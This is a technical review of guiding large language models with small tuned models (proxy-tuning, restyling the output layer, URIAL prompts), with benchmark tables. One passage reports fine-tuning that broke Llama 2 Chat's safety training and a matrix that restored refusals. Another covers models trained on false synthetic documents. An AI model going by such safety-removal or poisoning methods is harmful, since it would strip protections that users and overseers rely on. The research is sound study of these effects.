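Guidance leaves the large model's weights and knowledge unchanged, but the guided answer may not reflect that knowledge. If tuning damages the small model, the damage becomes part of the offset. Suppose the small model favored the correct answer over a wrong one by 2.0 before tuning and by only 0.5 afterwards. The offset then reduces the correct answer's lead by 1.5. If the large base model favors the correct answer by 1.0, the guided model will favor the wrong one by 0.5.

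Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA results show that leaving a model's weights unchanged is not enough to get the most accurate answers. At 70B, guidance from a small model tuned on trivia questions scored 62.7%, close to full tuning at 63.1% but well below the 75.3% scored by LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The gap between LoRA and full tuning is consistent with full tuning damaging knowledge. Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that trivia answers are already close to what the base model would write, so a light method can learn the task easily.

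Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, later steered the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model with small models of two sizes, the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They used a chat model as the small tuned model for TruthfulQA, and tuned the small model on the task for the other benchmarks. They also tested a version that adjusts α at every token so that guidance changes the large model's probabilities about as much as tuning changed the small model's, measured by KL divergence. Scores are in percent.

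| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base, 13B | 36.4 | 46.1 | 51.3 |
| Small tuned, 1.1B | 33.7 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| Guided by 1.1B | 48.7 | 31.5 | 39.9 |
| Guided by 1.1B, adjusted α | 53.8 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Small tuned, 7B | 52.1 | 60.0 | 56.2 |
| Guided by 7B | 52.8 | 61.0 | 56.2 |
| Guided by 7B, adjusted α | 57.1 | 61.6 | 57.2 |
| Directly tuned, 13B | 56.4 | 61.9 | 57.9 |

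The TriviaQA result with the 1.1B model closely matches the Yo-Yo Ma example. The guided model scored 48.7%, far above either the small tuned model or the large base model alone. The grader accepts only an exact match, so the small model probably contributed the bare-answer format, while the large base model contributed more of the facts.

The same small model lowered the large base model's scores by 14.6 points on TruthfulQA and 11.4 points on MMLU, bringing them close to its own. The large model still had the knowledge, but the offset was strong enough to override it. Adjusting α recovered much of the loss on MMLU and less on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, the 1.1B model with adjusted α did slightly better than the 7B model at full strength (53.8% to 52.8%), which suggests that the full offset often suppresses facts the large model could have supplied.

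When guided at full strength, the 7B model scored less than a point higher on MMLU and TriviaQA than the small tuned model alone. The two models were fairly close in size, so the larger one had less extra knowledge to contribute. Llama 3.1 8B was eight times the size of the small model that guided it, and it beat that model's MMLU score by far more.

If the offset sometimes overrides the large model's facts, one remedy is to let the pretrained model choose the words that state them. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, trained a classifier to choose whether the pretrained or the tuned model generates each token. They report much less hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Their method also changes the rule for picking a token from the probabilities, so the pretrained model's knowledge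 may not account for all of the improvement.

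## How much of the gain can restyling alone produce?

A guided model's gain combines the effects of a new style and of anything else in the offset. To estimate how much is due to style, researchers can replace the offset with a change too simple to carry much besides style, then measure how much of the gain remains.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried this with chat models. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling tokens, without changing how it works out the relationships between them. Deep knowledge is the ability to capture those relationships and extract meaning from them. These definitions are too loose to classify individual tokens, so as a proxy, they count anything a base model can gain from a change to its last layer as superficial.

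### Changing only the last layer

Chen and colleagues froze the network that produces the base model's hidden representation, *h*, and trained only a correction, ΔW, to the final matrix, W:

restyled logits = (W + ΔW)*h* = W*h* + ΔW*h*

The last term, ΔW*h*, is an offset like the one in guidance, but much more limited because it is only a weighted sum of numbers the base model has already computed.

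To train ΔW, they gave the base model and its aligned version the same text and minimized the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, summed over all positions. This is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. They avoided ordinary tuning on a set of answers because those answers might contain knowledge that the aligned model lacks.

The table shows their results for Llama 2, in percent. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and its column gives the share of answers to which a GPT model gave the highest harmfulness rating. URIAL is a prompt by Lin and colleagues, discussed below.

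| Model | GSM correct | ToxiGen toxic | AdvBench harmful | TruthfulQA true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 3.7 | 77 | 66 | 34 |
| Base with URIAL prompt, 7B | 4.9 | 0 | 7 | 41 |
| Restyled, 7B | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Chat, 7B | 23.0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Base, 13B | 6.6 | 85 | 80 | 23 |
| Base with URIAL prompt, 13B | 17.7 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Restyled, 13B | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Chat, 13B | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

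Restyling removed toxic and harmful answers as completely as chat tuning did. It recovered 53% of chat tuning's gain on GSM at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94% at 7B and 67% at 13B. Chen and colleagues report averages of 58% for GSM and 78% for TruthfulQA, which match restyling's total gain across the two sizes divided by chat tuning's total gain.

The GSM scores come from 1,319 questions and are fairly precise. The TruthfulQA scores come from only 100, so the 2-point difference between the restyled and Chat models at 7B is too small to be meaningful, though the 16-point difference at 13B is probably real. The 13B base model also scored 11 points below the 7B one on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues measured 49.1% for the same 13B model on the full benchmark. The 13B model is unlikely to know less than the 7B one, so a better way of answering could recover much of the gap by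 itself.

The training and test questions also came from the same four benchmarks, although no question was in both sets. The correction could therefore learn how the aligned model handles arithmetic problems or misleading questions in particular, and it might do worse on other requests.

Restyling recovered less of the arithmetic gain in two other model families.

| Base model | Share of GSM gain recovered | Share of TruthfulQA gain recovered |
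|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% |

The Qwen figure for GSM is rough because direct tuning added only 8.5 points, and restyling's 3.2 points could be due to chance. The Mistral figure is more reliable because tuning raised the GSM score further, from 22.4% to 44.0%, while restyling raised it only to 27.7%. A base model that already solves more problems may have less to gain from a better layout, so the 58% for Llama 2 is probably not typical of newer models.

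Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the restyled Llama 2 matched the aligned model at each position in 100 test answers. The base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, where the correction brought the KL divergence close to zero. The correction worked less well later in the answer, where a model has to work out the solution it introduced at the start.

### Right steps and a wrong sum

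On one GSM problem, the correction led the model to the right method but not the right answer. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignored the quantities, added the three prices and answered $203. The restyled model began "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by its quantity to get $204, $160 and $330, but then added these up to $894 instead of $694.

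The aligned model got the sum right. Given the aligned model's solution, the base model would have written 8 where the aligned model wrote 6. The base model therefore already had the mistake, and restyling didn't fix it. Chen and colleagues conclude that arithmetic requires combining information across tokens, which changing the last layer can't do.

In another problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The restyled model's solution started with a sensible plan, to multiply the number of sprints per week by the distance of each, but then used three sprints instead of nine. Its answer was 180 meters, the same as the base model's, when the correct answer is 540. The arithmetic was correct, but the model had missed part of the question.

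Restyling was enough for a third problem, about an alarm that rings 4 times, then three times as long, then half as long as that. The base model produced a long run of meaningless additions. The restyled model wrote out the three steps and reached 22, as the aligned model did. (The paper prints 12 as the correct answer, apparently by mistake.)

These are selected examples, and Chen and colleagues don't count how many failures came from arithmetic and how many from misreading. Giving the restyled model a calculator would help separate the two. If its GSM score then matched the aligned model's, arithmetic errors would explain most of the missing 42% of the gain.

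### Carrying the style to a larger model

The correction ΔW can't move from a 7B model to a 13B one, because the two models' hidden representations have different lengths and arrange information differently. But models in a family usually share a vocabulary, so Chen and colleagues trained a second version that reads logits instead:

aligned logits − base logits ≈ M · top-k(base logits)

Here M is a trained matrix, and top-k sets every logit outside the base model's *k* highest to zero. A larger *k* gives M more information, because the aligned model's choice is more often among the *k* tokens. But the logits of unlikely tokens are mostly noise, which differs between models. In a test on ToxiGen, raising *k* to about 500 helped on both model sizes, but raising it further made M less accurate on the 13B model.

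They trained M on the 7B base and Chat models, then attached it to the 13B base model. Toxic and fully harmful answers fell to zero again, and TruthfulQA rose from 23% to 55%, the same score as with the 13B model's own correction. GSM rose 10.2 points, from 6.6% to 16.8%, while the same matrix raised the 7B model's score by 7.4 points, to 11.1%. The larger gain on the 13B model fits the idea that restyling elicits ability, since the larger model has more ability to elicit.

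The GSM results can be compared with those of proxy-tuning from the same 7B pair, because Liu and colleagues report the same scores for the 13B base and Chat models.

| Change to the 13B base model | GSM correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 0% |
| Matrix M from the 7B pair | 16.8 | 40% |
| Its own corrected output layer | 22.6 | 62% |
| Full offset from the 7B pair (proxy-tuning) | 26.4 | 77% |
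| Direct tuning | 32.4 | 100% |

The matrix alone produced about half of proxy-tuning's gain (10.2 of 19.8 points), using only the large model's own most likely tokens and without running either small model. So at least half of the offset's gain for Llama 2 on GSM doesn't seem to require a small model to process the problem. Proxy-tuning also beat the 13B model's own corrected output layer by 3.8 points, which suggests that the offset has some effect that a linear change to the large model doesn't reproduce.

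The matrix could also restore refusals. Chen and colleagues tuned the 7B Chat model on data other researchers had designed to break its safety training, and the share of fully harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching the matrix cut the share to 8%, while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by only one point. With the URIAL prompt, 93% of answers were still fully harmful.

### Is a change to the output layer only style?

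The restriction applies to one token at a time. When the correction replaces a heading mark with "To", the frozen network takes that word as input for the next token, so everything that follows may change. The restyled model multiplied Toula's prices by the quantities, whereas the base model only added the prices. Chen and colleagues class this as a more structured style, but it's also a different procedure, and it accounts for most of the improvement in that answer.

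The correction can also use anything the network has already computed about the content. Suppose, for example, that one entry of *h* is 1 when a question repeats a popular myth and 0 otherwise, and that the original matrix ignores this entry. If ΔW adds 3 times the entry to the logit of "No", the model will start rejecting myths, and its answers on TruthfulQA will go from false to true without it learning any new fact. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests but still answers arithmetic problems has to tell them apart, and the frozen network must be computing most of that distinction.

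The method may also make the opposite error and count some habits of style as deep, if they depend on the text in ways that a weighted sum can't express. The 58% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the role of style. It's closer to a measure of elicitation, because it shows how much a model can gain when its network computes nothing new at each step.

An even simpler change can raise mathematics scores. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to a frozen model's hidden representation. At the last layer, the vector works much like a fixed bias that makes the same tokens more likely at every position. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

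This vector promoted the token "To" most, mainly as the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The word contains no mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the base model.

The effect was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap and mostly promoted "Step". That model was already instruction-tuned, so it probably had fewer bad openings to correct.

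Sinii and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a vector one layer earlier, so that the last layer could process it. When they made the vector skip that layer, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. Part of the improvement in mathematics therefore requires further computation, and changing the output alone cannot produce it.

The tokens involved in a change may look stylistic even when the change improves reasoning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors on GSM for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and listed the 50 tokens closest to each, which a language model then sorted into topics. The layer 17 vector was close to words about checking steps. The layer 30 vector, near the end of the network, was close to linking words such as "because", "therefore" and "however".

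### Restyling with a prompt

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL, the three-example prompt that *Nudging* used as a baseline, to demonstrate an assistant's style without any training. They adapted its system prompt from Llama 2 Chat's, and the whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long. The example questions are about types of renewable energy, how to question a suspect lawfully, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organized, and the one about torture is a refusal that includes a suggestion to seek guidance. The prompt is the same for every request, so it can't contain the facts that a particular answer needs.

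They tested it on 1,000 requests. GPT models rated each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL's prompt closed 91% of the gap for Llama 2 7B, and the two stronger base models did better with the prompt than after tuning. The style of the examples seems to matter more than their subject. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples chosen for their similarity to each request, both well below URIAL's 4.33. However, URIAL also has a system prompt, so the examples may not explain all of its higher score.

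Factuality ratings also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL. The prompt may have drawn out more of what the model knew, or GPT-4 may have rated tidier answers higher. People agreed with 87.8% of the GPT models' preferences between pairs of answers, but tidiness may sway people too, so this agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

URIAL does much worse when a program checks the answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it closed only 6% of the GSM gap for Llama 2 7B and 43% for the 13B model. In *Nudging*, it closed 97% for the 70B model. The experiments differ, but the trend suggests that the prompt helps only a model that can already do the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues caution that coding and mathematics may still require tuning.

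Chen and colleagues' comparison also favors their method. They trained their correction on the aligned model's predictions for questions from the test benchmarks, while URIAL uses three general examples. Their other baseline, the base models tuned on LIMA's small set of general examples, has the same disadvantage. LIMA tuning raised the GSM score to only 5.8% at 7B, and it increased toxicity from 77% to 86%.

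*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) independently tested URIAL and found it less effective than Lin and colleagues' ratings suggest. It compared base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. URIAL gave competitive scores on the first turn, but it matched the tuned version only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because its examples all end after one answer.

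A base model can imitate a tuned model more closely if its prompt also gives hints about the answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) prompted base models with examples and rough hints about content. The resulting answers were as similar to aligned models' answers as the aligned models' answers were to each other. Because hints about content go beyond restyling, this result can't show how much restyling alone can achieve.

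### Fixed rules and word statistics

Even if tuning changes few tokens, it may be hard to work out which ones to change. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to a weak chess program that matches a strong one on 95% of moves, where choosing the other 5% could still be very complicated.

To find out how simple the changes could be, they wrote three rules by hand and added their scores to the logits of Llama 2 7B. The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second adjusts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for instance to make "I" and "should" less likely. The third penalizes tokens that the model has already used.

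A language model then compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with them, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no information about any question, so any task knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. But the answers were often poor. When asked how US states got their names, the base model wrote about the country's size and its first European settlers. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of three sample answers really good, an explanation of kickball.

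Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to add a particular writing style using word statistics. An n-gram model is a table of how often each token follows the one or two tokens before it. Ahmed built such tables from *Don Quixote*, news headlines and the abstracts of research papers, and used them to adjust TinyLlama's logits:

new logit = old logit + λ · Σ wₙ log Pₙ(token)

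Pₙ is the token's probability from the tables for *n*-token sequences, wₙ is a fixed weight and λ sets the strength. Ahmed scored the generated text by its perplexity under the n-gram model, which is lower when the text resembles the source.

The only setting that helped was the *Don Quixote* tables with λ at 0.1, which lowered perplexity by 24.7%. An instruction to write in the style of Cervantes lowered it by 76.7%. No value of λ improved the match for headlines or abstracts, and at high values the model repeated itself, in one case writing "You're welcome" over and over. Ahmed attributes the failures to the n-gram model's short context, which leads it to favor tokens that fit the last two words but not the wider text.

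The formula may be a bigger problem. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the method changes only the tokens listed in the tables. If the program follows the printed formula, it lowers the scores of words found in the source and leaves all others unchanged. At full strength, a word that follows the previous two in half of all cases in *Don Quixote* loses at least 0.4. This would explain why the share of generated tokens that were among the headlines' most common fell from 83% to 45% as λ rose to 0.9. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adding style through logits. Proxy-tuning avoids this problem because it subtracts the small untuned model's scores.

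## Can a small model bring a new domain or new facts to a large one?

Most of the small tuned models discussed so far were chat models, whose tuning mainly taught them a style of answering. A small model trained further on code or recent news is a harder test of the claim that guidance transfers only style, because its tuning data may include material missing from the large base model's training data.

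### When does a new fact get through?

Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive. The large base model learned the old name (A) and favors it over the new name (B) by 2 logits. If only these two names are plausible, A has 88% of the probability. The small model also favored A, by 1 logit, until its developers trained it on recent articles. It now favors B by 3, a shift of 4 logits towards B. Guidance adds this shift to the large model's log-odds, so the guided model favors B by 2 and gives it 88% of the probability.

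The table shows this example and three variations on it.

| Case | Large base model | Small model before tuning | Small model after tuning | Guided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | A by 2 | A by 1 | B by 3 | B by 2 |
| The large model is more confident | A by 6 | A by 1 | B by 3 | A by 2 |
| The small model learns B less firmly | A by 2 | A by 1 | B by 0.5 | A by 0.5 |
| The small model knew B before tuning | A by 2 | B by 3 | B by 3 | A by 2 |

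On its own, the small tuned model would answer B in every row, but the guided model answers B only in the first. In the last row, the small model had learned B before tuning, so the subtraction cancels it. Guidance can therefore transfer a fact only if the small model learned it during tuning, and firmly enough to outweigh the large model's confidence in the old answer.

If the articles were wrong and A were still the chief executive, the same arithmetic would replace a correct answer with a false one.

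### Offsets that contain names and numbers

An offset can contain quite specific facts, as Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, showed. They studied 20 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Other researchers had tuned each one on synthetic documents that made false claims about one of five subjects, such as Roman concrete or the approval of a drug. To find out what a model had learned, they generated text from

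T + β(T − U)

with β set to 1. This is the guidance formula with the tuned model itself in place of the large base model. They didn't ask the models any questions, and started the text with a single word such as "The" or with nothing at all.

A language model then summarized 50 of these texts for each tuned model, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the false claims, and a 5 required at least five. Sixteen of the 20 models averaged 4 or more. These summaries gave more detail than the token lists of Kocher and colleagues, which identified the subject of the tuning data but not its claims.

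The formula also includes the tuned model's own logits, so some facts would appear even without the offset. With β set to 0, which removes the offset, a 1-billion-weight Gemma model still averaged 3.71, but a 32-billion-weight Qwen model averaged only 1.82. The Qwen model's average rose to 4.36 when Brzozowski and colleagues set β to 2 and switched off a filter that excluded improbable tokens. The offset probably accounts for much of that improvement, but switching off the filter may also have helped.

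The models also learned about a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom the language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly made up. She appeared in 25–56% of the documents on four of the five subjects, and in the generated texts on all five. If a developer used one of these models for guidance, the offset could transfer such unintended details along with the intended facts.

Brzozowski and colleagues did not use these offsets to steer a larger model. A direct test of fact transfer would be to add one of the offsets to a large untuned model and then ask that model about Roman concrete.

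### Code, trivia and arithmetic

Liu and colleagues steered larger models with small ones that had learned a new domain or task. For code, they used CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama 2 7B trained further on general code and then on Python. For trivia and arithmetic, they tuned Llama 2 7B on the training questions from TriviaQA and GSM.

CodexEval has 164 problems, each of which gives the start of a Python function and describes what it should do. DS-1000 consists of Python problems from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the evaluation used 200 of them. Both code scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. All scores are percentages.

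| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model, 7B | 68.9 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| Large base model, 13B | 33.7 | 26.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| Guided model, 13B | 65.7 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| Directly tuned model, 13B | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| Large base model, 70B | 62.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| Guided model, 70B | 70.7 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| Directly tuned model, 70B | 89.2 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

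The next table gives these scores as the share of the gap closed, along with the same figure for the small tuned model alone.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, 13B | 71% | 54% | 84% | 84% |
| Small tuned model alone, on the 13B scale | 78% | 89% | 84% | 77% |
| Guided, 70B | 32% | 28% | 98% | 76% |
| Small tuned model alone, on the 70B scale | 25% | 41% | 59% | 53% |

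The code tests are fairer to the base models than most of the chat benchmarks. A pretrained model given the start of a function will naturally write the rest, and the tests check only whether the code works. The 13B model's rise from 33.7% to 65.7% on CodexEval is therefore probably a real gain in programming ability. But the small code model alone scored higher than the guided model in three of the four comparisons, so anyone who wanted that ability could have used the small model instead.

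At 70 billion weights, guidance closed only about 30% of the gap on code, compared with 88% for chat tuning. Directly tuned models scored higher on CodexEval as they grew, from 68.9% to 78.6% to 89.2%, so size helps a model that trains on code itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger general pretraining doesn't help once a model has been tuned for a domain, but that can't fully explain the result. Guidance adds only the difference between two small models, so it misses whatever the large model would have learned from the code that the small one could not.

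Guidance may also make the ten attempts too similar. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens. If the large base model favors one by 2 logits and the offset adds another 2, that token's probability rises from 88% to 98%. This helps when the token is right, but the loss of variety can lower a score that counts only the best of ten attempts.

The large model contributed more on TriviaQA and GSM. The guided 70B model beat the small tuned model by 6.9 points on TriviaQA and 13.3 on GSM, and these leads must come from the large model's pretraining.

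### What does exact-match scoring hide?

TriviaQA counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer or a listed alternative. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to test performance on a particular task, since the style of the answer is often part of a task. But a model that replies "The capital of France is Paris" would score zero if the only accepted answer is "Paris".

In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 36.7% on TriviaQA, while its chat version scored 0.17% and a version tuned to summarize news articles scored 0.19%. The tuned models can hardly have forgotten nearly every answer they knew. They presumably scored so low because they had learned to reply in full sentences.

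The 17.5-point gain from guiding the 70B model on TriviaQA therefore reflects both facts and the habit of giving a bare answer. The small model probably supplied few new facts. It trained on about 88,000 questions, but the test questions were different, and Ye and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts hardly helps a model answer questions about other unfamiliar facts. Scoring the replies again, this time accepting any that contain the right answer, would show how much of the gain came from the format.

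Fan and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing guidance with a prompt containing five worked examples, which can show a model what an answer should look like. Guidance did better, but combining the two made little difference on tasks for which they had a matching small model. This suggests the offset and the examples supply much the same thing.

The GSM results show that guidance can transfer a convention that the large model would be extremely unlikely to follow otherwise. More than 99.7% of the guided models' answers put the final result after four hash signs, as the training solutions do.

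A fact is harder to learn this firmly. The hash signs appeared in all 7,473 training solutions, and the small model was trained on the whole set twice. Even a prominent fact might appear in only a few documents, so tuning may not shift the small model's predictions enough to overcome the large model's preference for another answer.

### Adjusting the strength of guidance for each token

Fan and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong specialization" for adapting a larger model with small task-tuned ones. They argue that no single guidance strength, α, suits every token, because some tokens depend more on the small model's tuning and others on the large model's general knowledge.

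To adjust α, the program tries values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 at each token, and keeps the one that minimizes

[KL(G‖L) − KL(T‖U)]² + [KL(L‖G) − KL(U‖T)]²

Each letter stands for a model's next-token probabilities, and G is for the guided model. The KL divergence appears in both directions because the two values generally differ.

This method matches the amount of change in the large model to that in the small one, whether or not the change is correct. In the example of the new chief executive, with only two possible tokens, the best α is 1.0, so the answer still changes to B. If the large model favored A by 6 logits, the best α would rise to 1.3. The method would therefore apply a larger shift to a more confident model, although A would still be the more likely token in this case.

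The table shows the percentage of the gap closed when small models steered the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. A negative figure means the guided model scored below the unguided one. The news summaries are scored by how many pairs of neighboring words match a reference summary.

| Task | 7B model alone | Guided by 7B | Guided by 7B, adjusted α | Guided by 1.1B | Guided by 1.1B, adjusted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
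| Arithmetic (GSM) | 75 | 76 | 80 | 25 | 28 |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | 88 | 94 | 98 | −93 | −57 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 79 | 82 | 104 | 62 | 87 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 96 | 83 | 97 | 65 | 84 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74 | 75 | 88 | −170 | −44 |

Adjusting α improved the result in all ten comparisons. With the 7B model, it closed an average of 90% of the gap between the 13B base model and the directly tuned model. Fan and colleagues report 96.4% because they divide the guided model's average score by the directly tuned model's. The 13B base model would score 63% on that measure without any guidance. For the 1.1B model, they report 72.9%, but the scores for the five tasks imply that it closed only about 25% of the gap.

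A weak model seems able to pass on a format much more easily than a skill it has barely learned. Guidance from the 1.1B model closed well over half of the gap on both news summaries and trivia, where the form of the answer strongly affects the score. It closed only about a quarter of the gap on arithmetic.

### Several small models at once

Fan and colleagues tried to make one large model handle several domains by steering the 13B model with four 7B models, each tuned for one task. The program used only one of the four at each token. The table compares the results in percent. None of the four models had been tuned for MMLU, a test of general ability.

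| Model | GSM | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | News summaries | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base, 13B | 6.9 | 46.1 | 36.5 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Guided by the one matching 7B model | 39.3 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 15.3 | – |
| Guided by all four 7B models | 34.9 | 42.3 | 22.5 | 10.5 | 51.3 |
| Directly tuned on all four tasks, 13B | 39.0 | 44.4 | 62.8 | 17.0 | 50.6 |

Arithmetic performance held up fairly well in the combination, but the TriviaQA score fell to 22.5%, well below that of the unguided model. Answer format probably explains most of this loss. The chat and summarization models score almost nothing on TriviaQA because they don't give bare answers, and their offsets would push the large model towards longer answers.

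Choosing between small models by the size of their probability changes can produce sensible results. On a question about abstract algebra, the arithmetic model had the most influence, especially early in the answer. But the calculation doesn't identify the subject of a question. The four models together closed only 19% of the gap to direct tuning, using Fan and colleagues' average over the tasks and MMLU.

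### Recent news

Questions about recent events are a better test of fact transfer, because guidance can't elicit a fact that the large model never learned. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA, a collection of questions from news sites. The questions date from June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and did not let users continue a partly written answer. Liu and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions and applied the offset only to the letters A, B, C and D. This rules out most changes of style, because the offset could only change which letter the model picked.

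| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Small untuned model, 7B | 28.4% |
| Small tuned model, 7B | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with guidance | 56.5% |

The gain of 2.3 points is about 80 questions out of nearly 3,500, which is too large to be chance. It is modest compared with the small model's own gain of 8.8 points, but GPT-3.5 could already answer more than half of the questions. If the small model's gains were spread evenly over all the questions, only about 4 of those 8.8 points would have come from questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

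However, the conditions were unusually favorable. To save computing power, Liu and colleagues used Google to find ten articles for each test question and trained the small model on those articles. They call the result an "oracle" expert. A general sample of recent news would contain much less about the events in the test, so a small model trained on it would probably help less.

The test may also underestimate what an offset can transfer, because its questions are multiple choice. An article might report who won an election, but not that the answer to a particular question is C. The small model therefore had to connect the fact to the correct letter, and before tuning it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In free text, the offset could have directly raised the probability of the winner's name.

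The offset could also have corrected a tendency in GPT-3.5, such as choosing C too rarely. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* reports that even a fixed bias, which contains no facts about any question, can improve scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues could have tested this explanation by training a second small model on unrelated articles. If its offset produced no gain, the recent facts would be the likely cause of the 2.3-point gain.

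### Medicine in six languages

In *Apollo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned small models on medical text in six languages and used guidance to pass this training on to Qwen-7B, a general model. They suggest that hospitals could improve a large model this way without sharing private medical data with its developer.

The table compares the change in Qwen-7B's score on medical exam questions with the amount of medical text in the training data. The last column gives the score of a 1.8-billion-weight medical model used on its own. This model is from the same project and is based on a smaller Qwen model. Scores are in percent.

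| Language | Medical training text, millions of tokens | Qwen-7B, unguided | Change with guidance, points | Medical model alone, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,434 | 41.7 | −1.9 | 45.4 |
| Chinese | 574 | 49.5 | +1.9 | 62.9 |
| Spanish | 104 | 45.1 | +1.5 | 42.2 |
| Arabic | 10 | 28.3 | +1.4 | 34.7 |
| French | 9 | 37.7 | +5.6 | 38.0 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 25.6 |

The English score fell, while French, which had very little training text, improved most. If guidance mainly transferred medical facts, we might expect the largest gains in the languages with the most training text. Medical facts learned in one language may help in another, but that wouldn't explain the fall in English. The published French scores fit a test of 321 questions, so the French gain was about 18 questions, and chance could account for much of it.

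The Chinese result resembles the one for code. Training raised the 1.8B medical model's score to 62.9%, from 40.1% for the Qwen model it started from. Yet guidance raised Qwen-7B's score by less than two points, leaving it far below the small medical model. In Hindi, both models scored near chance, so there was little knowledge to transfer.

### Mixing probabilities instead of adding an offset

*TuneShift-KD* (2026) notes that there is still little research on moving specialist knowledge from one tuned model to another. It retrains the target model, using prompts for which the tuned model assigns a high probability to its own response and a low probability to the untuned model's response. This gap is a sign that the prompt draws on the specialist training.

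Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, leave the large model unchanged but don't use an offset. They train a small model on text from one domain, then mix its next-token probabilities with the large model's:

mixed probability = α · small model's probability + (1 − α) · large model's probability

Mixing can transfer a fact that an offset can't. Suppose the large model favors the old chief executive by 8 logits, and the small tuned model again gives the new one a probability of 95%. An offset of 4 logits would leave the new name at about 2%. An equal mixture would give it about 48%, however confident the large model was. Mixing also keeps facts that the small model knew before tuning, because no subtraction cancels them, but it keeps the small model's old mistakes too.

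Cao and colleagues trained their small model to imitate a system that searches a collection of domain text for similar passages and predicts the tokens that followed them. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

| Model | Clinical notes | Financial news | Refugee rulings |
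|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.01 | 16.04 | 9.86 |
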